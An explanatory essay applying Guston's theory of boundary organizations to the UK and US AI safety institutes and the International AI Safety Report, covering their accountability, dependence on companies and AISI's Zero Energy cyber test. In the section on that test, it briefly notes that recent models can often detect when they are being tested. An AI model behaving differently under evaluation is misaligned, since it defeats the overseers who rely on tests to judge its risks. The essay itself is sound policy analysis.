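# Boundary organizations: AI safety institutes between science and politics

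## Guston's theory of boundary organizations

A boundary organization works between science and politics, draws participants from both, and answers to both. David Guston, an American political scientist, proposed the concept around 2000 to explain how certain offices serve both researchers and politicians without losing the support of either. His own cases came from US research policy and environmental policy, and scholars of international relations later applied the term to bodies that advise governments on global problems. The AI safety institutes that several governments have founded since 2023 to test advanced AI systems and advise on their risks are in a similar position.

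Governments need expert advice because legislators and officials must decide on matters, such as air pollution, that few of them understand in technical detail. Leaving the facts to scientists and the choices to politicians works as long as everyone agrees on where the facts end and the choices begin, but in contested cases people do not. What to assume where data are missing, for instance, is partly a technical question and partly a question about who should bear the risk of a mistake.

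### Boundary work

Sociologists use the term *boundary work* for the arguments and practices people use to separate science from non-science. They first used it to explain how scientists defend their community against fraud and pseudoscience. The idea fits a "constructivist" view of science, which holds that no single method or test permanently settles what counts as science. People draw the line in particular disputes, often far from any laboratory, and can redraw it. "Essentialists do boundary-work; constructivists watch it get done," the sociologist Thomas Gieryn wrote, in a line Guston (2000) quotes in *Between Politics and Science*.

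*Contested Boundaries in Policy-Relevant Science*, by Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, describes how environmental and health regulation in the US threatens the authority of science. The rule-making process takes the evidence apart and exposes its weak points. The agency must then reconstruct a plausible scientific rationale for its decision to be legitimate. Scientists, officials and interest groups compete over who may interpret the evidence, and they all talk about where science ends and policy begins.

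Guston's theory starts from a finding in Jasanoff's later study of the committees that advise US regulators. As Guston summarizes it, policy making became harder when scientists and policy makers insisted on a clean division between science and policy, and easier when they deliberately blurred it. Jasanoff's cases vary in how much blurring was enough, and Guston complained that they come with no instructions for reproducing the right amount.

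Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, described two ways to mishandle the boundary between science and politics, which he called the politicization of science and the scientification of politics. In each, people in one enterprise unthinkingly copy the norms and practices of the other. Neither label implies that science was free of values beforehand, or politics free of reason, though critics have accused the theory of assuming this.

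### Boundary objects and standardized packages

People can cooperate across an unsettled boundary if they share something to cooperate around. Susan Leigh Star and James Griesemer developed this idea from the early history of the Museum of Vertebrate Zoology at Berkeley. The museum depended on its director, its main patron, university administrators, and the amateur collectors and trappers who supplied specimens. The online essay *Boundary Objects* recounts that each came to the project with different concerns. Star and Griesemer called the things such people share *boundary objects*, which are flexible enough for each group to use for its own purposes, yet "robust enough to maintain a common identity across sites".

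The standard example in Guston, Clark and colleagues (2000), *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, is a patent on a research result. A scientist can use the patent to establish priority or make money, and a politician can use it to measure how productive publicly funded research has been, without either having to adopt the other's view of what the patent is for.

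A *standardized package*, a term from the sociologist Joan Fujimura, combines boundary objects with common methods. It is sturdier than boundary objects alone and changes what people do on both sides of the boundary. Guston's example is the cooperative research and development agreement, a contract for joint research between government scientists and a private firm. At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), specialists at first negotiated each agreement project by project. Over time they wrote a model agreement, which can encourage scientists and firms to collaborate more often.

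The distinction between boundary objects and standardized packages is less clear than their definitions suggest. Guston's book classifies a patent, this time on a recombinant bacterium, as a standardized package, on the grounds that policy makers treat a field more generously as it yields more patents. The same kind of document can therefore be either one, depending on whether anyone changes their conduct because of it.

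Guston's main reservation about both devices was that they depend on consent. Researchers may stop patenting, or politicians may stop accepting patents as a meaningful measure. The sociologist Kelly Moore had extended the idea to whole organizations, such as the public interest groups that American scientists set up in the mid-twentieth century, but could not explain why some of those groups lasted and others collapsed. Guston wanted to explain what keeps the arrangement stable.

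### The three criteria

The proposal first appeared in February 1999. *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston 1999) analyzed the NIH Office of Technology Transfer and conjectured that organizations like it exist wherever politics meets science. Participants in a workshop at Rutgers University that December looked for further examples in environmental policy, including the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution with money from government and carmakers. The book and the workshop report followed in 2000, and the article on environmental policy in 2001.

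The workshop report gives three criteria. A boundary organization

- provides the opportunity, and sometimes the incentives, for people to create and use boundary objects and standardized packages;
- involves actors from both sides of the boundary, together with professionals who often mediate between them;
- exists at the frontier between politics and science, with "distinct lines of accountability to each".

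One of Guston's examples of a boundary organization is the technology transfer office at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In the 1980s Congress passed a series of laws that moved intellectual property rights from the government to the institutions and researchers it funded. The office helped NIH scientists secure and market those rights by producing patents, licenses and model agreements. Its staff included scientists, lawyers and licensing experts, according to Guston's essay *Retiring the Social Contract for Science* (2000) in Issues in Science and Technology. Politicians could point to patents and royalties as evidence that research produced results, while researchers gained money for their laboratories, contacts in industry and personal income.

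Many bodies would meet the first two criteria. Any advisory committee with a few officials on it involves both sides, and most produce some document that both can use. The accountability criterion mainly distinguishes boundary organizations from expert committees in general, and the argument for stability depends on it.

### Why two principals should produce stability

That argument borrows principal-agent theory from economics. In this theory, a *principal* who wants a task done but cannot do it directly delegates it to an *agent*, who does it for money or some other reward. For example, patients delegate to physicians, and governments delegate research to scientists.

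The trouble is that the agent knows more than the principal. In 1884 the geologist John Wesley Powell told a commission of Congress that it was "impossible to directly restrict or control" scientific work by law, because research needs constant adjustment by the people doing it. Guston takes this unequal knowledge to be the central fact of science policy. It creates two problems, both with names from the insurance business:

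- *Adverse selection*, or hidden information, arises before the delegation. The principal cannot tell which candidate is competent or shares the principal's aims. Health insurers face it because the people keenest to buy a policy are those likeliest to fall ill.
- *Moral hazard*, or hidden behavior, arises afterwards. The principal cannot see whether the agent is doing the job. Fire insurance gives owners a reason to burn down their buildings, and a research grant gives scientists an opportunity to spend the money on a different project that interests them more.

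Principals monitor their agents, as fire insurers do when they send investigators to suspicious fires, and offer them incentives, such as a discount for installing sprinklers. For some decades after the Second World War, the US government did little of either with its scientists. It trusted them to police themselves and expected basic research to lead to useful products without further help. From the late 1970s, misconduct cases and a weak economy eroded that trust. NIH acquired an office to oversee investigations of research misconduct, which was a form of monitoring, and a technology transfer office, which provided incentives. In his essay, Guston classifies both offices as boundary organizations.

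So far the scientists have been only agents. Guston also treats them as principals, with the boundary organization working for both them and the politicians. Each side relies on the organization for something and can withhold something the organization needs. If the staff lean too far towards one side, they lose the support of the other. They therefore have an incentive to settle internally, case by case, what counts as science and what counts as politics, in a form that both sides will accept. The boundary looks settled to outsiders, though the staff keep negotiating it every day. Guston calls this solution "almost Madisonian", after the American founder who wanted competing interests to check each other. He pictures an organization on a slope that cannot slide either way because it is "tethered to both".

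A legislature can hold a boundary organization to account by cutting its budget, but the scientific community has no treasury and takes no votes, so it has to use other sanctions. The workshop report gives an example from Guston's study of the International Research Institute for Climate Prediction, which makes seasonal forecasts for users such as farmers and dam managers. There the scientific community judged the technical quality of the forecasts, had a say in whether the institute's future proposals won funding, and could decline to work with it. These sanctions are real but diffuse, because they are spread over many people who need not act together. In most of the cases, the political line of accountability is much easier to find on paper than the scientific one.

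Guston's concept differs from *boundary-spanning*, a similar-sounding idea in the sociology of organizations. Boundary-spanning refers to what an organization does to exploit opportunities or fend off threats from its surroundings, such as giving outsiders a seat on its board. Its purpose is to insulate the organization from outside authority, and the boundary separates members from outsiders. Guston, by contrast, claims that a boundary organization is stable because it is exposed to two opposing outside authorities. The Dutch scholar Arie Rip had already noticed that research councils have two patrons, the state and the scientific community, and concluded that this leaves them relatively independent of either, whereas Guston emphasized the stability of the boundary.

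### The Office of Technology Assessment

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) is the best-known example of a boundary organization, and also the most troublesome. Congress created it in 1972 to study the likely effects of new technologies. Kunkle (1995) writes in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* that Congress mainly wanted technical advice from outside the executive branch. The OTA produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other studies before Congress cut off its funding in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020).

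The design of the Office of Technology Assessment forced it to deal with both parties. Six senators and six representatives sat on its governing board, a structure that *Science and Congress*, a history in The New Atlantis, calls "rigidly bipartisan". Only the board, committee chairs and the senior members of the minority party could request a study. The office could not recommend a single policy and had to set out options with their probable consequences, as Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors* for the New York Times. Supporters told Leary that both sides of a floor debate often quoted the same report.

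In the workshop report, Guston interprets neutrality as the sensible strategy for the Office of Technology Assessment, which answered to both parties. The staff brought the parties' differences into the office, negotiated them for each study, and issued something that either party could use. The political scientist Bruce Bimber had already explored a similar question in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress*, which uses the office to test a theory about how an institution's structure shapes its experts' strategies.

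The example is limited, though, because Democrats and Republicans are both political principals. It shows how answering to two parties affects an agency, but not how answering to both politicians and scientists does. Guston offers it only as something "akin" to the logic of a boundary organization.

A new Republican majority abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had fewer than 200 employees and cost $22 million a year, as part of an effort to shrink the budget of Congress. Guston attributes the closure mainly to fiscal discipline, which would make the cause external to the office. Critics in Congress complained that its reports arrived after the relevant legislation had been written and that other agencies did the same work. But the office's supporters gave the explanation most damaging to Guston's theory. John Gibbons, its director for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone,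 you belong to no one." Supporters told Leary that the office had been so neutral, and so insulated from direct contact with most members, that the new committee chairs barely knew it.

If Gibbons was right, the arrangement that kept the office balanced also left it without anyone who would fight for it. Amo Houghton, the Republican in line to chair its board, did try to save it and failed, so even a principal's active support was not enough when the wider majority felt no attachment to the office. The stability claim becomes very hard to test if its defenders reply that the office closed because it had stopped pleasing one of its principals, since any organization that closes must then have displeased somebody. It is easier to defend the more modest claim that answering to two rivals gives an agency strong reasons to be even-handed, while its survival depends on how much each rival would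 miss it.

Congress still wanted the advice. It never repealed the statute, and in 2019 the House voted $6 million to revive the office, though the final act left the money out. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office opened a science and technology office that same year at the direction of Congress and planned to expand it from 49 analysts to 140.

### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

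Survival is a crude measure of success for an advisory body. The usual alternative comes from Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, who studied water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries. They asked what information needs before anyone acts on it, and built up the answer from a simple story. A lone scientist advising a lone official has to know which questions matter to the official, otherwise the advice is useless. Add another scientist who disagrees, and the official must decide whom to believe. Add another official with different interests, and both will ask whether the process that produced the advice was fair to them. The three qualities are:

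- *Salience*: how relevant the information is to the choices an actor faces, including whether it comes in time.
- *Credibility*: whether an actor sees it as scientifically plausible and technically adequate.
- *Legitimacy*: whether an actor sees the process behind it as unbiased, procedurally fair and respectful of the values and concerns of those affected.

Salience, credibility and legitimacy are all judgments by an audience, so one report can be credible to a ministry and illegitimate to a farmers' union. Cash and colleagues argue that each quality has a threshold, and that advice usually fails if it falls below any one of them. The Global Biodiversity Assessment, for example, had little influence on its intended readers, the parties to the biodiversity convention, because it answered questions they were not asking. Improving one quality can also weaken another. Bringing officials in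 to frame the questions makes advice more salient, but may make it less credible if people think politics has biased the science. Keeping officials out has the reverse effect. Researchers can therefore investigate Jasanoff's problem of how much to blur the boundary between science and politics by asking the audiences.

### Objections

Clark Miller, a political scientist who took part in the Rutgers workshop, thought from the start that it was misleading to picture science and politics as two sides. His example in the workshop report was the Subsidiary Body for Scientific and Technological Advice, which serves the UN climate convention. Its members are formally government representatives with relevant expertise who supply scientific advice, but they behaved more like a legislative subcommittee, asking other bodies for advice and judging it.

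Much of their work concerned rules for counting greenhouse gas emissions. These rules mix facts and values throughout, since someone has to decide what a country must count as well as how to measure it. In a later paper, *Boundary Organizations*, Miller (2006) describes a standard that included methane from cows but not from deer, on the argument that nations are responsible for their farms but not for wild animals. Miller calls such mixtures *hybrids* and the work on them *hybrid management*, which includes combining technical and political elements into a usable standard, taking standards apart to expose hidden assumptions, deciding which institution should settle which question, and vouching for the result. Bodies that do this work can have considerable power over both scientists and politicians. Miller thinks Guston's theory understates that power by portraying these bodies as always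 dependent on the approval of both groups.

Some of this criticism misreads Guston, who never held that science and politics are pure before they meet. A boundary organization is meant to internalize a boundary that is "provisional and ambiguous". The objection to his accountability criterion is stronger. The criterion requires an observer to identify separate scientific and political principals, which may be impossible for a body of government delegates who rule on technical standards. Miller's 2006 paper narrows the dispute. It keeps the term "boundary organization", treats hybrid management as one of several tasks such bodies perform, and suggests that the original theory reflects American politics, where people take unusual trouble to keep science and politics looking separate. In international settings the two are less sharply divided, and an organization may have to create a boundary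 before it can bridge one. *Toward a general theory of boundary work* (Clark, Tomich and colleagues, 2010), which Guston co-authored, similarly called for differentiated support for multiple forms of boundary work.

International relations scholars have also criticized the concept. Compagnon and Bernstein (2017), in *Nondemarcated Spaces of Knowledge-Informed Policy Making*, argue that the metaphor fits global institutions badly, because the spaces where scientists, policy makers and other interested parties deal with each other do not match the international organizations that analysts call boundary organizations. They also find the concept's assumptions about *coproduction* weak. Jasanoff uses this term for the way people produce knowledge and social order together, and Guston had presented boundary organizations as places where it happens. Compagnon and Bernstein see the main challenge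 as generating knowledge that politicians can use, and they think politics is likelier to capture science than the other way round, which would mean that the two principals were never evenly balanced. McCarthy (2025) still finds the concept useful at the international level, and concludes in *International Boundary Organisations and the Knowledge-Governance Interface* that such bodies are "imperfect yet essential" places to deliberate on science and technology. This defends the organizations more than the theory, since a forum can be worth having even if it is not clearly accountable to anyone in science.

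At the workshop, Charles Powers, who helped found the Health Effects Institute, came close to raising perhaps the hardest objection to Guston's theory.

[Correction: the one-sentence paragraph above slips into the first person and should be deleted. The text below replaces it.]

In Guston's account, the principals decide whether a boundary organization has succeeded. A last worry is that both principals can be satisfied and wrong. Charles Powers, who helped found the Health Effects Institute, proposed a different standard at the workshop. For a boundary organization, he said in the workshop report, "competent truth-seeking must be a higher principle than its own survival". The two standards conflict whenever an honest finding would offend a principal badly enough to end the organization. Salience, credibility and legitimacy do not resolve this conflict, because they also depend on what audiences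 think.

Guston's best reply is that one of the principals is science, whose members have reason to punish bad work. Cash and colleagues add that credibility can come to reflect accuracy over time, as users learn whether forecasts came true. Both replies depend on outsiders who can check the work against a record of results. Miller would set the principals aside and ask whether the problem the organization exists to address is improving, but admits that its contribution is hard to isolate because so many other things affect the outcome. William Clark, who closed the workshop, wanted reviewers from outside the structure who could tell whether one of the principals had "stolen the agenda". He counted setting up such a review among the difficult design problems.

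## Do AI safety institutes meet the criteria?

The UK and the US announced the first two AI safety institutes in November 2023, around the time of a summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Japan set one up in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that all three were technical bodies inside government, focused on the safety of advanced AI rather than AI in general, and had no regulatory powers. Most of their work revolved around safety evaluations, in which staff give a model tasks to find out what it can do and how it might cause harm, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack.

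The EU's AI Office does similar testing but also regulates the European market, so Araujo and colleagues treated it as a different kind of body. In CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety*, Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, defended its lack of powers. She argued that the most advanced models were so new and changing so quickly that the institute had to stay nimble and concentrate on research.

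### AISI and CAISI

The UK institute, AISI, began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. No law created it. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), is a policy paper that the science secretary presented to Parliament. It became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and is still part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

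The AI Security Institute (AISI) has grown quickly. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put its funding at £100 million until 2030. By mid-2026 it reported £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff, over £15 million in grants for outside research and priority use of government supercomputers. Its staff could also test leading models before their public release.

The US institute started with much less, about a dozen staff and $10 million. Rob Reich, a Stanford political philosopher who worked there from April 2024 to January 2025, recalled in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* (2025) that Congress never authorized or funded it. The Department of Commerce therefore paid for it with leftover money from its own budget. The institute's main job was to test models under voluntary commitments that the Biden administration had negotiated with AI companies in 2023. In June 2025 it became the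 Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI.

No published study appears to apply all three of Guston's criteria to these institutes, so any verdict has to be extrapolated from his theory. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* comes closest, applying the idea of a boundary object to the word "safety" itself. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the word for everything from civil rights and lost jobs to biosecurity, so people with quite different worries could work together under it. Araujo and colleagues describe the institutes, though not in Guston's vocabulary, as a bridge between three parties (governments, industry and society) rather than Guston's two.

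### One test, three users

Guston's first criterion is whether an organization helps people create things that both sides can use. AISI's clearest example is a test called Zero Energy, whose results it published in December 2026. Zero Energy is a cyber range, a simulated company network on which people or models practice attacks. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building it with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defense agency, reviewed the design.

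Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, this one contained no weak path for models to find. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. However, a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. They also ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so according to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the results do not describe what members of the public can do with the models.

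Researchers can use these runs to measure both the models and the range. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. AISI also learned that its hardest test was too easy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the staff had expected the range to last much longer. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) discusses the consequences for measuring cyber capability.

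OpenAI used the same runs differently. It had rated both models "Critical" for cyber capability under its own safety framework, and AISI said that the results support that rating. The government used the results to warn the public. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC told organizations that the progress of advanced models "changes the risk calculus" for all of them. None of the three had to accept another's view of what the test was for, so Zero Energy fits the definition of a boundary object at least as well as Guston's patent does.

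This fit also creates a problem, because a state body that confirms a company's rating on the company's own scale lends public authority to a private standard. Reich often worried that people would take the US institute for a "safety certification agency", although it ran only a narrow range of tests on particular risks. A test that found no dangerous capability would be especially easy to misread. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, points out that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one, and that recent models can often detect when someone is testing them. If the Astra models had failed to break in, a researcher would have concluded only that they failed under those conditions, but a company or a minister might have taken the result to mean that they were safe.

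### Is Inspect a standardized package?

AISI also publishes Inspect, open-source software for building and running evaluations. It is a plausible candidate for a standardized package, which has to change what people do on both sides of the boundary. Anyone can build on it, and institutes in other countries can use it even where they have no shared authority. Rost counts it as a partial safeguard for AISI's work, because the software would still exist if the institute closed.

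Inspect's effect on research is clearer than its effect on politics. A common tool lets evaluators in different places run the same test in the same way, which matters because, by Reich's account, each company had been making up its own version of "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults). But a minister does not need to know which software produced a result. Unless officials start to require tests in this form, or make different decisions because of Inspect, it is only a method shared by evaluators, some of whom work for governments.

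The agreements that give institutes access to AI models may be a better candidate, since they resemble the NIH's template for research agreements. The US institute signed detailed agreements with AI companies on how its staff could access a model and when each side would share information about the tests. If governments and companies settled on a common form for these agreements, it would change how both behave, but the two sides would be government and industry rather than politics and science.

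### Who works there

The institutes meet the second criterion, participation from both sides, fairly easily. AISI's interim director in mid-2026, Adam Beaumont, had been chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. Its chief scientist and research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the prime minister's AI adviser and had previously led OpenAI's governance team.

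In the US, Kelly came to the institute from the White House and Reich from Stanford, which kept paying him. Reich joked that costing the government nothing was one of his chief qualifications. Stanford Impact Labs' *Stanford's Rob Reich to Serve as Senior Advisor* describes the Stanford program that helped make his loan to the institute possible.

The people who represent science in these institutes have often worked for the companies whose models they test. The institutes can still meet the criterion, but this makes it harder to say whom the scientists answer to.

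### Who can hold an institute to account

The third criterion requires a distinct line of accountability to each side. AISI is clearly accountable to the political side. A ministry houses and funds it, ministers can change its remit without passing a law, and a parliamentary committee scrutinizes it.

In April 2026, Rost assessed AISI as one of six ways of governing AI, using a four-point scale of strong, adequate, strained and failing. Rost defined accountability as whether others can see what a body does, make it explain itself and impose consequences, and rated AISI adequate because it publishes its evaluations and answers to Parliament. The main gap was that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company declines to give access to a model before release. Rost rated AISI's legitimacy as strained because a ministerial decision had created it, its mandate had shifted twice in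 15 months, and its scope no longer included bias, discrimination and broader harms to society.

Rost stresses that these are one analyst's judgments, and another analyst might mark the borderline cases differently. The judgments also leave Guston's question open, because a body could score well on Rost's test without answering to scientists. Parliament, ministers and the public are all on the political side.

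The most valuable thing AISI needs from scientists is probably their labor. If AISI's technical staff believed that ministers were distorting the results, many could find work elsewhere, and the people AISI hoped to hire could decline to join. But people also leave jobs for better pay or a shorter commute, so a resignation is an unreliable sign of the quality of an institute's science.

Peer review is a more precise sanction, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) sometimes submits to it. Its study of how AI models persuade people appeared in *Science*, whose reviewers could have rejected it. But AISI published the Zero Energy report on its own website, under the name of a team. It had good reason to publish quickly, because a warning about hacking loses much of its value during months of review. Outside researchers will also struggle to repeat the test, because they would need OpenAI to give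 them the models with the safeguards off. The usual scientific checks may therefore be weakest on the findings that matter most to the government.

Scientists can also ignore AISI's reports or decline to use its software. But AISI awards millions of pounds in research grants, which gives researchers who hope for one a reason not to criticize it too loudly. Unlike the climate forecasting institute that Guston studied, AISI gets its money from a ministry rather than through proposals that scientists help to judge. AISI has outside advisers, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and the US institute also asked for criticism. The Institute for Advanced Study's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024) records a meeting at which outside experts gave its leaders feedback. Advisers and guests can say what they like, but an institute can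 disregard them with few consequences.

Reich considers AI research immature as a profession, with far fewer shared norms and standards than medicine or law. This suggests a further difficulty, because a scientific community can punish bad work only if its members roughly agree on what bad work is. In AI testing they often do not. Part of the US institute's mission was to develop the missing standards, so the supposed agent was helping to write the rules by which its principal, the scientific community, would judge it.

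Scientists therefore look more like a constituency that AISI has to keep reasonably happy than like a principal. They never delegated the testing of AI models to AISI and have no organized way to punish it. Guston could fairly reply that the scientific sanctions in his own cases were also diffuse. The difference is one of degree, but it is large enough that AISI only partly meets the third criterion.

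### The companies

Guston's definition does not include a third party such as the AI companies, although firms appear in his cases. The NIH office negotiated with them, and carmakers helped pay for the Health Effects Institute. But AISI can test an unreleased model only if the developer provides it, whereas a scientist can sample the air without a carmaker's permission.

Developers do this voluntarily and can stop at any time. AISI cannot compel them to disclose anything, change a model or block a release, so Rost rated it as failing on "corrigibility", the power to correct or halt the systems it oversees. In the Zero Energy test, for example, AISI examined a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13. OpenAI launched the model within days, without needing AISI's approval at any stage, and AISI published its findings on December 1. Rost gave the companies' own voluntary commitments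 a better mark on the same measure because companies can at least modify their own models. AISI's mark therefore reflects its lack of power more than the quality of its work.

If the power to withhold something makes a group a principal, the companies fit the definition better than scientists do. There are only a few of them, and a single company can end AISI's access to an important model. AISI therefore depends for access on the same companies it examines.

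An institute that depends on companies' goodwill for access risks being captured by them. It might soften a finding, avoid an awkward question or delay publication to keep that access. Araujo and colleagues reported criticism that the institutes' close relationship with industry, though productive, might affect their impartiality. AISI, for example, has senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and a research agreement with Google DeepMind. This does not show that AISI has softened a finding, but a quiet decision not to investigate something would leave little trace.

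Defenders can reply that access produces knowledge the government could not get otherwise. Without OpenAI's cooperation, AISI could not have tested the Astra models with their safeguards off before release, and ministers would have had only the company's account of what the models could do. AISI says its collaborations also show it how companies develop their models and let it support the companies' safety decisions.

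Reich adds that companies have selfish reasons to cooperate. Government testing lets them say that someone else has checked their work, and it may give them some protection from liability after a disaster. No company had left the American arrangement by the time he left. But companies have this incentive only while testing benefits them. A company that expected an embarrassing result could decline the test and, as Rost notes, would not have to tell anybody.

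Zero Energy does not settle whether AISI is independent, because AISI and OpenAI agreed. A "Critical" rating reflects badly on a product's safety, but OpenAI had already announced it. It would be much better evidence of independence if AISI published a finding that a developer disputed and still received access to that developer's next model.

### What the renamings changed

A change of government is a useful test of the stability that Guston expected from having two principals, and AISI passed part of it. A Conservative government founded the institute, and the Labour government that took office in 2024 kept it and renamed it in February 2025, replacing "safety" with "security".

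Rost and Reich disagree about how much else changed. Rost says AISI's focus narrowed from broad AI safety to national security, which removed civil society groups' concerns from its scope. Politicians rather than technical experts made the change, and Rost counts this against both the institute's resilience and its legitimacy. Reich, speaking a month after the announcement, saw only a change in branding.

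AISI's later work partly supports Reich. In mid-2026 its research areas included cyber misuse, but also whether AI systems behave as their makers intend, how they might influence people's views, and how society can adapt to them, which is a broad agenda for a security body. But Reich overlooks what excluding bias meant to the people who study it. AISI still had a place for researchers who worry about losing control of AI systems, but no longer for those who study discrimination. "The scientific community" is too simple a description of the second principal if ministers can please one part of it and drop another.

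The American case looks more abrupt. *AI Governance* (2026) describes the US institute as "dismantled and repurposed" in less than two years, and treats this as proof that bodies housed in government are politically fragile. "Dismantled" is a strong word for an organization that still exists under another name. Reich reported in March 2025 that most of the staff he knew were still there. He hoped the institute's narrow focus on national security would make it as useful to President Trump as it had been to President Biden.

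If Reich was right that the institute might survive because each new government finds it useful, its survival would give little support to Guston's argument that boundary organizations are stable because they balance two principals. The institute would be answering mainly to one, the government. Nothing in Rost's or Reich's account suggests that scientists had a say in AISI's new remit, either. The institutes have been more durable than their critics feared, but politicians could still change what they work on.

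The international network of institutes has been less robust. It began in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten government members. Reich recalls that its founders had to decide whether to base it on democracy and human rights, which would exclude China, or on the science of AI safety, which would admit any government body that wanted to join. He saw good arguments for both. This was boundary work, because the choice between a political and a scientific identity would determine who could join. According to Rost, the network has since weakened, as the US withdrew from commitments to joint testing. It too has dropped "safety" from its name.

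### A space between fields

The sociologists Gil Eyal and Anna Thieser describe AI safety without assuming there are two sides. They analyzed 168 job advertisements from the careers site 80,000 Hours, according to Stanford PACS's *Technology, Culture, and Power Speaker Series* (2025). Employers wanted people with contradictory qualities, such as academic rigor and an interest in industry innovation, or independence of mind and skill at teamwork. A later version of the research, *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, also analyzes safety experiments and maps who publishes with whom. In that map, people with mixed credentials connect universities to companies.

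Eyal and Thieser call AI safety a "space between fields", a trading zone in which universities, companies, nonprofits and governments collaborate and exchange resources. They think the vagueness of AI safety work is useful because it attracts people who would not otherwise cooperate.

This accounts for the institutes' staff better than Guston's theory does, and it can include the companies. Leung's career, for example, is unsurprising in a space where people are expected to move between a laboratory and the prime minister's office. But Eyal and Thieser are describing a whole area of work rather than an organization, and a job advertisement cannot show who can cut an institute's budget or refuse it access to a model. Their account has no equivalent of Guston's third criterion, which draws attention to how little scientists could do about AISI's remit.

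The two descriptions can both be true, since an organization that answers mainly to ministers can still work in a space where everybody trades. But Guston expected the boundary to look fixed to outsiders, whereas Eyal and Thieser expect its ambiguity to remain visible. The record so far fits Eyal and Thieser somewhat better, because the British institute went through four names in less than two years.

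## The International AI Safety Report and the UN Panel as boundary organizations

Besides testing models, AISI helps run the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task. Its secretariat has nine staff from AISI and five from Mila, the Montreal research institute that the Report's chair, Yoshua Bengio, founded. Since February 2026 the UN has also had an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel), which Bengio co-chairs.

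People usually compare such bodies with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. *Science for transformative change* (2024) reports that many studies examine the IPCC as a boundary organization. Nobody appears to have applied Guston's three criteria to the Report or the UN Panel, so any verdict on them extrapolates from his theory.

### How the Report is made

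The UK government commissioned the Report at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the EU, and asked Bengio to chair it. Pouget, Dennis and colleagues point out in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (2024) that the UK set the procedures on its own and gave the chair full editorial control. An interim version appeared in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025. AI then changed so quickly that the writers issued two updates in late 2025, before the second edition came out in February 2026.

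According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), more than 30 writers, mostly from universities, research institutes and think tanks, drafted the second edition under Bengio, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists reviewed the early drafts. A consolidated draft then went to senior advisers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, to civil society groups, and to 18 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It also went to an advisory panel of people nominated by over 30 countries and international organizations. Panel members could give "technical feedback only". The writers used the comments they thought appropriate, and Bengio was ultimately responsible for the text.

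The Report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) summarizes the procedures, under which contributors should work towards consensus but may record dissent in the text. Ireland's nominee dissented in the interim version, objecting that its tone was "excessively negative".

The writers may also cite research that has not passed peer review. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, explains that they judge a source by its originality, its impact, and how open it is about its methods and limitations. They could hardly exclude unreviewed research, because much of the leading work on AI never goes through a journal, but readers therefore have to trust the writers' judgment more than they would in an older field.

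### Whom the Report answers to

The Report works well as a boundary object. In the second edition, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote a foreword about building trust so that people adopt AI and prosper from it. The Indian minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote one about inclusion and fair access to data and computing power. They introduced the same text without having to accept each other's reasons for wanting it. The rule against recommendations helps, because a minister can use the evidence without taking on anyone else's policy.

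The organization behind the Report is harder to define. It has no permanent home and consists of a chair, a writing team that forms for each edition and a secretariat on loan. It easily meets the criterion of participation from both sides, because academics write, government nominees comment and civil servants mediate, but it is less clear whether it meets the accountability criterion.

Scientists' main sanction is reputational. A contributor who thought the text distorted the evidence could withdraw, and people would notice if Hinton or Russell did. Scientists have no equally visible sanction against AISI, whose test reports appear under a team's name.

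On the political side, the UK has far more influence over the Report than any other government. It commissioned the Report, supplies most of the secretariat and holds the copyright, so it could probably stop the next edition by withdrawing its support. The other governments nominate advisers, but the writers are free to reject the advisers' comments. If these governments dislike the result, they can do little more than refuse to endorse it.

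### The American refusal

Bengio confirmed that the US declined to sign the final version of the second International AI Safety Report in 2026, after American officials had commented on earlier drafts. The first edition had named the US Department of Commerce, but the second lists nominees from China, the EU and the UK, among others, and none from the US.

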